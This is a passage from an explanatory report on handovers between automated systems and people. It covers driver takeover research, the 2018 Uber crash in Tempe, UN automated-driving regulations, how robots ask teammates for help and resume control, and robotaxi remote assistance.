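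Zhang and colleagues explain the slower responses by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Someone with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. Drivers may also respond quickly because they are panicking. Consistent with this, Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration, less steady lane keeping and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations may cause both the fast responses and the crashes, so a given driver wouldn't necessarily be safer responding more slowly.

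The time left after the driver takes over is a better guide than takeover time alone. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza cite an earlier review which estimated that each extra second of time budget lengthens the takeover by 0.27 seconds, so the driver has 0.73 seconds more after taking over. The gain was larger in their own experiment, where asking drivers nine seconds earlier lengthened the average takeover by only about 0.6 seconds, probably because drivers had to press the buttons whether or not they could see a hazard. In simulator studies, drivers can often take over just by steering or braking, so with a longer budget they have no reason to do so until the hazard gets close.

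The early request also gave drivers a chance to see the danger coming. The object on the test track was briefly visible about 11 seconds ahead, before the car in front hid it again. Twelve of the 16 drivers with the early request noticed it before the car in front moved aside, compared with six of the 17 with the late one. Drivers with the early request began steering 3.2 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 2.5 seconds for those with the late one. An early request would help less if the driver had nothing to see until the last moment.

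Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget for each takeover as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, researchers had recommended budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Subtracting the observed takeover times, which averaged 2.65 seconds, leaves an average buffer of 6 seconds. This is a rough guide, because some of the researchers tested only one or two budgets and had little basis for recommending any others.

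Liang and colleagues also expect results to improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then decline slowly. The decline partly reflects comfort and efficiency, since extra time eventually stops making takeovers safer. It could become a safety problem if drivers mistook a very early request for a false alarm and ignored it. The curve is a hypothesis that fits the studies reviewed, and they call for experiments to measure it.

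### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car on a road or test track. Drivers in a simulator cannot get hurt, so they may feel less need to respond quickly. Many experiments also require participants to keep playing a game or answering questions, whereas people on a real road can look up when the traffic worries them.

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies and found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments, which used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. Because these features occurred together, the result does not show that the simulator itself made the difference. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of simulator quality once they accounted for other factors. Only eight of the 36 studies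 reported crash rates, which limits conclusions about safety.

Drivers have had milder problems in more realistic experiments. On the test track, nobody crashed, and even drivers who got the late request had peak accelerations only about 1.2 times those of people using adaptive cruise control, who steered for themselves. In the BMW simulator, drivers coming out of automation had accelerations two to three times those of manual drivers. But the test-track drivers had time to take control before the hazard appeared, so part of the difference probably came from the earlier request rather than the real car.

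In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), all 30 participants switched off the automation within ten seconds of each request. This is encouraging, but the drives were short, and participants knew requests would come. The participants in the public-road attention study and the test-track experiment were all Volvo employees, with other people in the car. None of these experiments shows how a tired driver would respond when alone after two hours on a motorway.

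### Practice and needless requests

Drivers probably take over faster in experiments than they would in daily use, because participants get so much practice. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, and drivers are on average one second faster in their second takeover than in their first. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, a request to take over came every 30 to 45 seconds. The owner of a reliable car might go months without one, so each request would be more like the first in an experiment.

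Practice may also speed up hand movements without restoring attention. In the 2023 study in real traffic, drivers' responses were more strongly associated with where they were looking when the request came than with how many requests they had already received. Four requests within an hour are too few to show what regular training could achieve.

Drivers also learn from needless requests. Suppose a car reaches a real limit once every 1,000 km but also makes a needless request every 100 km. Ten of every 11 requests would then be needless, and a driver could reasonably learn to look for a problem before putting down the phone. That habit would delay the driver's response by seconds when a request was genuine. Experiments in which every request is genuine can't measure this effect.

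### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, describes the underlying problem. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person must watch the machine and step in when it fails, which is usually when the task is hardest. But people are bad at watching something that rarely goes wrong, and they lose skills they don't use. An operator who takes over must also work out, under pressure, what has been happening. More reliable automation gives operators less practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

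The evidence on drivers supports the claim about attention better than the claim about skill. The drivers in Gothenburg looked at the road much less when the car drove, but they were allowed to look away. For Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that only some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road. The experiments last minutes or hours, too short to show a loss of skill, which takes months or years. The rough driving in the BMW simulator came after a quarter of an hour of automation, too soon for driving skills to have faded.

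Bainbridge's argument also allows for handovers that go well. On the test track, a clear request returned responsibility to the driver, and 32 of the 33 drivers who received one said they understood that they had to act. The drivers who crashed in the 2018 experiments had been responsible all along but got no signal that the automation would not respond.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both the operator and the system.

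The operator had been at the wheel for about 19 minutes. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also attributes the crash partly to Uber's poor risk assessment, inadequate supervision of operators and failure to do enough about their tendency to become complacent. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

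The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, as Smart Cities Dive reports, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her. According to *Blind Spot*, each change erased the record of her earlier movement, so the system could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

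Even then it did not brake hard. Uber had disabled the system's emergency manoeuvres because they were erratic, and had added a one-second delay to stop the car from reacting to false alarms. The system alerted the operator after that delay, about 0.2 seconds before impact. The shortest average takeover time in the 129 studies was 0.69 seconds, so no driver could have used the warning. Uber had reduced needless interventions by relying on the operator to notice hazards without an alert.

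The crash fits Bainbridge's account of attention, since the company depended on a person to watch a machine that usually needed no help. The crash is weaker evidence that automation caused the inattention, because people also watch videos while driving without automation. The findings include no evidence that the operator had lost the skill to brake.

An attentive operator would have had a good chance of preventing the death. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 50 metres to stop. Without braking, the car covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, so an operator who saw Herzberg three seconds before impact could have stopped in time. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

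## What must a car do when it asks the driver to take over?

A driver may respond to a takeover request in two seconds, in ten or not at all, so a Level 3 car needs rules for what to do while it waits. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the first international rules of this kind. It covers *automated lane keeping systems*, which control steering and speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car that exceeds 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself when it needs to stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder.

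### When the car must ask

The car has to recognise every situation in which it must hand over, and its maker has to list the types of situation when applying for approval. How early the request must come depends on the cause:

- For a *planned event*, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, the request must come early enough that the car could stop before the event if the driver never responded.
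- For an *unplanned event*, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a lorry, the request must come as soon as the car detects the event.
- If a fault prevents the car from meeting the regulation's requirements, the request must come as soon as the car detects the fault.

The car must also ask drivers to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second, undo the seat belt, switch on the indicator, or press a pedal too hard for it to be an accident.

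### From the request to a stop

The driver must be able to see the request and also hear or feel it. At the same moment, the car must suspend any film or game on its own screens. It has no control over a phone in the driver's hand, although handheld devices slowed takeovers by more than a second in the studies Zhang and colleagues analysed.

The car keeps driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless it has to, for instance because something is blocking the road. Within four seconds of the request, it must strengthen the warning and include a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still does not take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

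The table shows the fastest sequence the rules normally allow when a driver never responds. It assumes the car stays at 130 km/h until it brakes.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Warns the driver and suspends entertainment on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 s | Has strengthened the warning by this point | 144 m |
| 10 s | Turns on the hazard lights and starts braking | 361 m |
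| 19 s | Comes to a stop | 524 m |

During the manoeuvre, the car should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², though it may briefly brake harder to get the driver's attention. It must stop in the lowest-risk place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or, if it can't get there, its own lane. The driver can still take over before the car stops. Afterwards, the hazard lights stay on, the car does not move again without the driver's input, and the driver cannot use the system until the engine next starts.

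Ten seconds is too long to wait after some failures. If the car loses its power supply or its brakes fail, it may start the manoeuvre at once, while still trying to let the driver take over safely. Manufacturers must declare which failures they treat this way. A single broken sensor does not normally count as one of them.

The car must also immediately brake as hard as necessary or swerve if a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent it. This applies whether or not the car has asked the driver to take over. It may delay handing over until the danger has passed, so that a driver who grabs the wheel in a panic does not interrupt the braking.

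### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

For a planned event, the ten-second wait and the braking limit determine how far ahead the request must come. A car that travels at speed $v$, waits for time $t$ and then brakes at rate $b$ covers a distance of

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the car covers 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 m before the exit. A driver who takes over after five seconds still has 344 m left, or about 9.5 seconds at that speed. If the car brakes more gently, at 2 m/s², the distance rises to 687 m.

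Unplanned events have no such minimum distance. The regulation requires the car to allow enough time for a safe transition but doesn't specify how much, and the car can't request a takeover for something it hasn't detected. Suppose it detects roadworks without lane markings 300 m ahead. At a steady 130 km/h, it would reach them in 8.3 seconds, before the ten-second wait was over. If it instead slows at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it can give the driver the full ten seconds, covering 261 m in that time, and then stop within another 32 m, just before the roadworks.

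If a load falls off a lorry and comes to rest 100 m ahead, the car would reach it in 2.8 seconds and has to brake hard, at about 6.5 m/s², to stop in time. This counts as an emergency, which the car must handle without the driver.

The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car waits for the driver, not a guaranteed amount of warning. How much warning the driver gets of an unplanned event depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect it and how much the car slows down, so the regulation ties the car's maximum speed to its sensors' range. At any permitted speed, the car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane.

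### Checking the driver

Drivers can switch the system on only if they are in the driver's seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over. The car must then keep checking that they are available. It needs at least two separate signs of availability from the last 30 seconds, based on measures such as blinking, eye closure, conscious head or body movements, and use of the controls. If it doesn't have them, it must warn the driver at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds without a suitable response, the car must ask the driver to take over.

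Suppose a driver falls asleep just after giving both signs, and the car uses the longest periods allowed. The car would treat the driver as available for the first 30 seconds, then start the warning. The takeover request would follow at 45 seconds. The car would start braking after 55 seconds at the earliest and, from 130 km/h, stop about 64 seconds and 2.1 km after the driver fell asleep. Makers may use stricter tests, and a camera that detects closed eyes could trigger the warning much sooner.

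A driver who is awake but absorbed in a film can also pass the availability test, so the test is a poor way to estimate how likely the driver is to be ready in time.

If a driver responds to a request only by taking hold of the wheel, the car also confirms that the driver is attentive before handing over control. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or keeping their head turned mainly towards the driving task. The force a driver needs to steer against the system also depends partly on signs of attention.

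However, the regulation does not require the car to confirm that drivers are attentive if they hold the wheel and either use the off switch or press a pedal. Drivers on the Swedish test track, who used buttons, typically took control before they had stopped looking away from the road. The check also shows only where a driver's eyes or head are pointing, so it would not have revealed a problem with the drivers who crashed in the 2018 experiments.

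Once the driver has control, the car must not automatically switch to a simpler system that keeps steering or holding its speed, so that the driver is less likely to think the car is still driving. The car may, however, gradually reduce its steering support while the driver gets used to steering again.

### The 2026 global rules

Regulation 157 covers one type of system on one type of road, but the rules the UN forum approved in June 2026 cover automated driving systems in general, from Level 3 upwards. These rules are set out in two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

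*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, says the rules require a feature that relies on a *fallback user*, the person on standby, to verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If the person is unavailable or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, meaning a safe and controlled state.

The new rules contain fewer fixed tests than Regulation 157 and rely more on the maker's safety management, monitoring of vehicles once they are on the road, and a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe. Japan's representative described them this way at a UN meeting in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

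Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this benchmark needs objective criteria and that an independent party should assess the safety case. It also wants crash reports to include whether the system asked a person to take over or tried to stop by itself, along with the distance vehicles have driven under automation. UN News reports that vehicles must carry a data recorder, so makers should have much of this information. Publishing it would help researchers learn how often handovers fail outside experiments.

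In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed more detailed requirements for handover (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The current text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, which makes it hard to establish how much time the driver has had. Under the proposals, an advance notice to get ready would not count as the start. The car would have to combine a visible warning with sound or vibration, strengthen the warning if the user did not respond as expected, and suspend activities such as films on its screens.

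Regulation 157 already has similar requirements for warnings and screens, and the car must strengthen the warning within four seconds. Other proposals go further by having the car reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle begins to respond unsafely. Drivers would also count as "suitably engaged" only once they were in a position to use the controls and had responded in a way that fit the situation. That response would be better evidence of readiness than where they were looking.

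None of these changes is in force. A new working group meets for the first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments. A separate document on how to interpret the existing text is due for adoption in March 2027.

### Legal status

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 entered the UN's Global Registry on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists twelve parties that voted for it, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The vote did not make the text national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party should now start incorporating all or part of it into its own rules, or notify the forum in writing if it finds that it cannot. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments on new voluntary guidance until at least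 July 2027.

UN Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, although some commentaries describe it as adopted. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than one fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations object, the draft will become a regulation and enter into force when that period ends in late January 2027. It will not apply to countries that object, and other countries can delay applying it by giving notice. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) expect the European Union to make compliance a condition for selling cars at Level 3 and above.

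China is not a party to the 1958 agreement and has its own standard, GB 44721-2026. The standard takes effect in July 2027 and requires driver monitoring at Level 3. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation was based on the global draft but had additional and more detailed provisions.

### The argument over Level 3

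*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) lists three makers that had put Level 3 systems on the market by August 2025. Honda launched the first in Japan in 2021, followed by Mercedes-Benz in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, and BMW in Germany in 2024. The American version of the Mercedes system was available on only two expensive models and worked only in conditions such as heavy motorway traffic, at up to 40 mph. The market may have changed since, but Level 3 was then rare compared with Level 2, which was already in 11.2 million of the cars sold worldwide in 2020.

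The case for Level 3 rests partly on objections to advanced Level 2 systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects to these systems because people are poor at supervising a machine and may have to step in within a split second, which is much the same reason Bainbridge gave. The Scottish Law Commission calls this the "problem of passivity" and recommends a clear legal line showing when the person in the seat is no longer responsible for driving.

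Level 3 can provide that line. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, also argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. Level 3 might also prevent some crashes caused by driver error, but Hua and colleagues report that researchers know little about how safe these systems are on real roads.

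The main objection is that the driver still has to take back control. Hua and colleagues consider misuse very likely, citing studies in which drivers slept, left their seats or drove under the influence. They also warn that ten seconds may not be enough to take over after a deeply distracting activity or when an obstacle suddenly appears.

Cost may be another reason for makers to skip Level 3. Under Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must handle failures, avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions, and stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. A maker has to build much of what a Level 4 car needs, but its customers still can't sleep during the journey. Technology companies such as Waymo and Baidu have concentrated on Level 4 taxis instead.

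Level 3 divides responsibility more clearly than hands-off Level 2, provided that the car can cope until the driver is ready. Its advantage over Level 4 is that makers can sell it before they can guarantee a safe stop in every case. Where a safe stop isn't guaranteed, safety depends on the driver responding in time.

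## How should a robot ask a teammate for help and later resume?

A car that reaches its limit can usually ask only one person for one kind of help. A robot that works among people can often choose whom to ask and what to ask for, and it can usually wait for an answer, but nobody around it is on standby to help.

### Kinds of request

Requests differ in how much effort they demand and how much control they transfer.

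| Request | What the person does | Who controls the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a choice | Says yes or no | Robot |
| Pick among options | Chooses one | Robot |
| Give missing information | Answers an open question or points to a map | Robot |
| Move an object | Gets up and changes the scene | Robot, usually while waiting |
| Demonstrate | Guides the robot through a movement | Human, for that movement |
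| Take over fully | Operates the robot | Human, until the robot resumes |

Effort doesn't always increase down the table, since sliding a chair aside can be easier than answering an open question.

A robot should usually make the smallest request that lets it continue. For example, when CoBot, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University, lost track of where it was, it asked the visitor it was guiding to click on its location on a map. This took about eight seconds, and the robot then drove on by itself. Steering it to the next meeting would have taken the visitor much longer.

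Small requests are a poor choice if they are unlikely to work. Suppose answering a question takes a person 8 seconds and a full takeover takes 60. Asking the question first, and requesting a takeover only if the answer doesn't help, saves the person time on average if the question works more than 13% of the time. If the person also needs 25 seconds after each interruption to get back into their own work, the question has to work at least 39% of the time. A robot should therefore ask for broader help when it can't tell what has gone wrong or has no time for a second request.

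### Wording a request

A short request such as "Help me" leaves the person to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) describes a better way to word requests, developed for a team of small robots that assembled IKEA tables. The robots' software checked before and after each step whether the parts were where the plan required. If they weren't, the robots paused, and the software identified what a person could do to fix the problem.

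It then searched for a sentence that a listener would interpret correctly. In simplified form, the score of a sentence $\Lambda$ for a desired action $a^*$ is

$$\text{score}(\Lambda) = \frac{\text{fit}(\Lambda, a^*)}{\sum_a \text{fit}(\Lambda, a)}.$$

Here $\text{fit}(\Lambda, a)$ measures how well the sentence describes action $a$ in the current scene. The sum covers every action the listener might think the robot means. Suppose there are two white table legs, and "Give me the white leg" fits both with a value of 0.9. That sentence scores 0.9/1.8, or 0.5. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the leg the robot needs with 0.8 and the other with 0.1, for a score of 0.8/0.9, or 0.89. A robot that considered only the fit to the desired action would choose the shorter, ambiguous sentence.

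Tellex and colleagues tested the wording online by showing people a scene and a request, then asking which of five videos showed the right response.

| Request | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| "Help me" | 21% |
| Fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2" | 47% |
| Best fit to the desired action | 52% |
| Best score with the listener model | 64% |
| Written by the researchers | 94% |

Modelling the listener helped, but the robots' small vocabulary still left many requests ambiguous. For example, many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

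In a second experiment, 16 people worked on their own assembly task for 15 minutes while the robots built furniture nearby. Half of them heard only "Please help me", and half heard specific requests from the listener model. People who heard the specific requests fixed the problem without a mistake 78% of the time, compared with 57% for the other group. They also solved more problems within the 60 seconds allowed (80% versus 70%), although this difference could be due to chance.

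About half of all requests were for the person to hand a part directly to a robot, which people found difficult even after practising. Tellex and colleagues suggest asking them to put the part on the ground near the robot instead. The researchers also had to step in 34 times to prevent damage or free the software from an endless loop, and good wording doesn't help with failures the robot can't diagnose.

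The robot also has to understand the answer. In *I Can’t Help Myself!* (Liang, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), a robot asked people for directions in two university buildings. In 47 of 68 conversations, the spoken directions were ambiguous without the person's gestures, as when someone pointed and said "Yeah, that way".

### Choosing whom to ask

CoBot couldn't press lift buttons, so it needed a person at the lift every time it changed floors. It could wait there for someone to come, or fetch someone from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, first surveyed 50 people about their preferences. Most thought the robot should check for people at the lift before disturbing anyone in an office, because someone already at the lift could help with little effort. Most were willing to walk up to 15 metres to help. Their willingness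 depended on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked and how often it had asked that week.

People also disliked unnecessary trips. If they reached the lift and found nobody else there, 69% would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with only 47% if someone else who could have helped had turned up.

The researchers built these preferences into CoBot's planning. The robot goes to the lift and waits for about as long as it would take to fetch someone. If fetching someone takes three minutes, the robot needs at most six minutes in total, twice as long as going straight to an office. When the wait runs out, it compares offices by their distance, the chance that someone is in and willing to help, and the chance that the trip will turn out to be unnecessary. If the person refuses or doesn't answer, the robot chooses another office.

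In simulations of two floors, people used the lift every five minutes on one and every ten on the other. A robot that always went straight to an office found help in under three minutes, but interrupted someone every time. A robot that waited first visited half as many offices on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one.

Real people were less predictable. When CoBot was new, it waited an average of one minute at the lift, because curious people followed it and helped. After the novelty wore off, it waited an average of 190 seconds before going to look for someone. Short trials can therefore overestimate how willing people will be to help a robot they meet every day.

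People's willingness to help also depends on whether they think a person is operating the robot. In the study of directions, a person operated it remotely in every conversation. Of those asked, 67% gave directions when the screen showed the operator's face, compared with 23% when it showed only a sound wave and the voice sounded robotic. Apparent autonomy may not explain the whole gap, because the "autonomous" robot's screen was also black whenever it was silent, which may have put people off.

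### How often to ask

Asking more often brings diminishing benefits. Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010), in *An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction*, sent CoBot along an 818-metre route to twelve meetings. The robot might be lost if its location estimates were widely spread or if they disagreed about which way to go next. When it asked for help only if both conditions held, it asked 8 questions and finished in 1,653 seconds, slightly faster than the 1,692 seconds it took without asking. When either condition was enough, it asked 62 questions and took 2,015 seconds. The 54 additional questions reduced its typical location uncertainty by only about 10 centimetres.

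Five real visitors then followed CoBot to four meetings each. Four of the five thought it asked too many questions, and four of the five said they would use it again. The visitor who wouldn't was the most bothered by the questions.

A larger and more recent study found that good timing can reduce workload. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking its labels for objects it had found. They could help by marking a point on the map, and the robot would go there before it resumed exploring. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it asked whenever it had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for ten seconds. In the remaining session, it decided when to ask using a rule trained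 in simulation to predict how well the robot would do alone and how much a person's help would add.

| | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to progress | | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked, because people had to keep checking on it. The learned rule reduced workload further, but its requests were fewer and better timed, so the study doesn't show how much each change contributed. Trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of its requests did not differ significantly between conditions. Most participants were novices, and half an hour with a robot may be too short for frequent requests to reduce trust.

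The training reward could have encouraged the robot to request help it didn't need, because progress after a person's help earned more than 6 points, compared with 1 for progress without help. To check whether help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored an average of 7.7 m² more with help.

The timing of requests can matter as much as their number. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a computer interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Mid-task interruptions made people slower, more anxious and more likely to make mistakes.

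A fleet can cause many such interruptions even if no single robot asks too often. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated delivery robots using 33,079 transport requests from a German hospital. Staff had to load each robot, unload it and sometimes clean it. A dispatch rule designed to minimise delays started 46% of robot trips when every mobile transport worker was busy, compared with 18% when the system assigned trips to robots at random. Sending a robot only when idle workers could serve it halved calls to staff and reduced delays, mostly because the hospital used robots less. Deliveries by people alone still had the shortest delays, so not sending a robot was often the best way to avoid interrupting staff in this hospital.

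### Transferring control and taking it back

A request for information needs only a question and an answer. When a person will reach into the robot's workspace or operate it, a safe transfer has five steps:

1. **Put the robot in a stable state.** The furniture robots paused as soon as a check failed. A robot carrying a hot pan should put it down first, because freezing would leave the person with a more dangerous problem.
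2. **State the problem and the time left.** The robot should also make clear which machine needs help. One participant who heard only "Please help me" complained that it was unclear which robot had the problem. The furniture robots gave up after 60 seconds, but their requests did not mention a deadline.
3. **Confirm that the person accepts.** CoBot asked people in offices whether they were willing to help before leading them to the lift. Until someone accepts, the robot remains responsible.
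4. **Show who is in control.** A light or a message on the robot should change at the moment of transfer. Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration*, argue more generally that robots must clearly convey their internal state and what they will do next.
5. **Confirm resumption.** The robot should announce that it is about to move, and check that the problem is gone and the person is out of the way.

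Robots have used different tests to decide when to resume. The furniture robots checked whether the missing condition was now met, then said "Thank you, I'll take it from here." The maze robot that Crockett and colleagues studied took one command from the person, then resumed if its confidence in the new position was high enough and sounded the alarm again if it wasn't. CoBot asked people to tell it when they had pressed the lift button.

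A sensor check and a person's confirmation can each miss a problem. A table leg may be in the gripper while the person's fingers are still around it, and a person may say "done" after pressing the wrong button. Where a mistake could hurt someone, the robot should therefore check the result with its sensors and also wait for the person to tell it to resume.

### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* occurs when someone misjudges a machine's state. During a handover, it is most dangerous when the human and the robot each treat the other as in charge, so neither acts. Suppose a robot holding a loaded trolley on a ramp asks a colleague to take over. The colleague puts a hand on the handle while reading the message. The robot registers the touch as acceptance and releases its brakes, but the colleague thinks the robot is still holding the trolley.

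A person may also start to help just as a request expires, and reach in as the arm begins to move. The furniture robots reduced this risk by saying "Never mind, I'll take it from here" when time ran out.

To prevent both mistakes, designers can require a signal that people wouldn't give by accident, such as holding down a button. The robot should keep control until it receives the signal, and the person should keep control until the robot has confirmed that it is resuming. A display alone isn't enough, since people may not look at it.

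### Switching at once or blending

Control can pass all at once or gradually. In a gradual transfer, the robot follows a mixture of its own command and the human's:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{human}}.$$

The human's share of control, $\alpha$, rises from 0 to 1 during the handover and falls back to 0 during the resumption. Suppose a robot is driving at 1 m/s when a person takes over with the joystick at rest. If control switches abruptly, the commanded speed drops to zero instantly. If $\alpha$ rises steadily over two seconds, the robot slows at a gentle 0.5 m/s².

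Blending the robot's and person's commands works well when the commands roughly agree. When they conflict, the blend can be worse than either command alone. If the robot steers left around a pillar and the person steers right, an equal blend drives the robot straight into it. Blending also makes it harder for people to tell how much control they have, which can lead to mode confusion.

In the review by Hagenow and colleagues, 32 papers blended human and robot commands, nearly three times as many as passed control back and forth. These counts don't show which approach is safer. A sensible compromise is to transfer responsibility at one clearly announced moment and use blending only to smooth the movement around it, with no blending needed if the robot has already stopped.

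### Wrong answers and silence

A robot that accepts every answer people give will sometimes act on wrong ones. CoBot allowed for small errors by treating a click on the map as an approximate location. *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) goes further by estimating how often each person responds and how often their answers are right.

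Suppose a robot is 80% sure that it is in corridor A, and the only alternative is corridor B. Someone who is right 75% of the time says it is in B. The probability of B rises from 20% to 43%, so A is still more likely. If a second person with the same accuracy independently says B, the probability rises to 69%, and the robot should switch to B. Asking the first person again would add almost nothing, because people tend to repeat their answers, whereas a robot can read a noisy sensor several times and average the readings.

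The robot can learn these estimates while it works. In a simulation with two helpers who responded 70% and 40% of the time, it estimated 67% and 41% after 5,000 runs. But a lost robot may not know whose office it is outside, so it can attribute a missed answer to the wrong person. The method also assumes that an unanswered question bothers nobody, though the person may have heard it and chosen to ignore it. The robot also loses time when nobody answers.

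When nobody answers, Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey have the robot take the best action it can without help. The furniture robots moved on to a different part of the assembly, and CoBot tried another office. An explicit refusal gives the robot more information than silence does. Someone who says "I don't know" may be happy to help with something else, but someone who says "no" may want the robot to ask less often.

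If the remaining options could injure someone or cause serious damage, the robot should stay in its stable state and call someone whose job is to respond. It should never treat the lack of a reply as permission to act.

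## What happens when the human is remote or the vehicle must stop by itself?

A robotaxi (a driverless taxi) has nobody in the driver's seat to take over. When it meets a situation it can't handle, it can contact a worker in a distant operations centre or stop by itself. But the worker may be busy, and the car may stop somewhere dangerous.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance is deferral rather than handover, because the vehicle's software keeps control. *Remote driving* is a full handover, in which a remote worker steers, brakes and accelerates over a network connection.

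Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses remote assistance, which its *Fleet response* (2024) compares to phoning a friend. For example, when a car's software can't determine whether traffic cones close its lane, it can send a question to a worker who sees the car's camera images. The worker can answer, suggest a lane or propose a path, and the software determines whether the car follows the advice.

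Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, likens this job to air traffic control. It contrasts Waymo with the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide, whose remote workers can drive the cars. techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) reports that Tesla told US Senator Edward Markey its remote workers also occasionally drive its cars, at up to 10 mph. Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

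Waymo can remotely prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, which is the closest it comes to remote driving. Only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Waymo's workers advise a car only when it requests help, and the car resolves most of its requests before anyone answers, according to a summary of the company's letter to Markey in Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*. The workers do not watch live video in case something goes wrong, so a car that doesn't detect its own mistake will get no advice about it.

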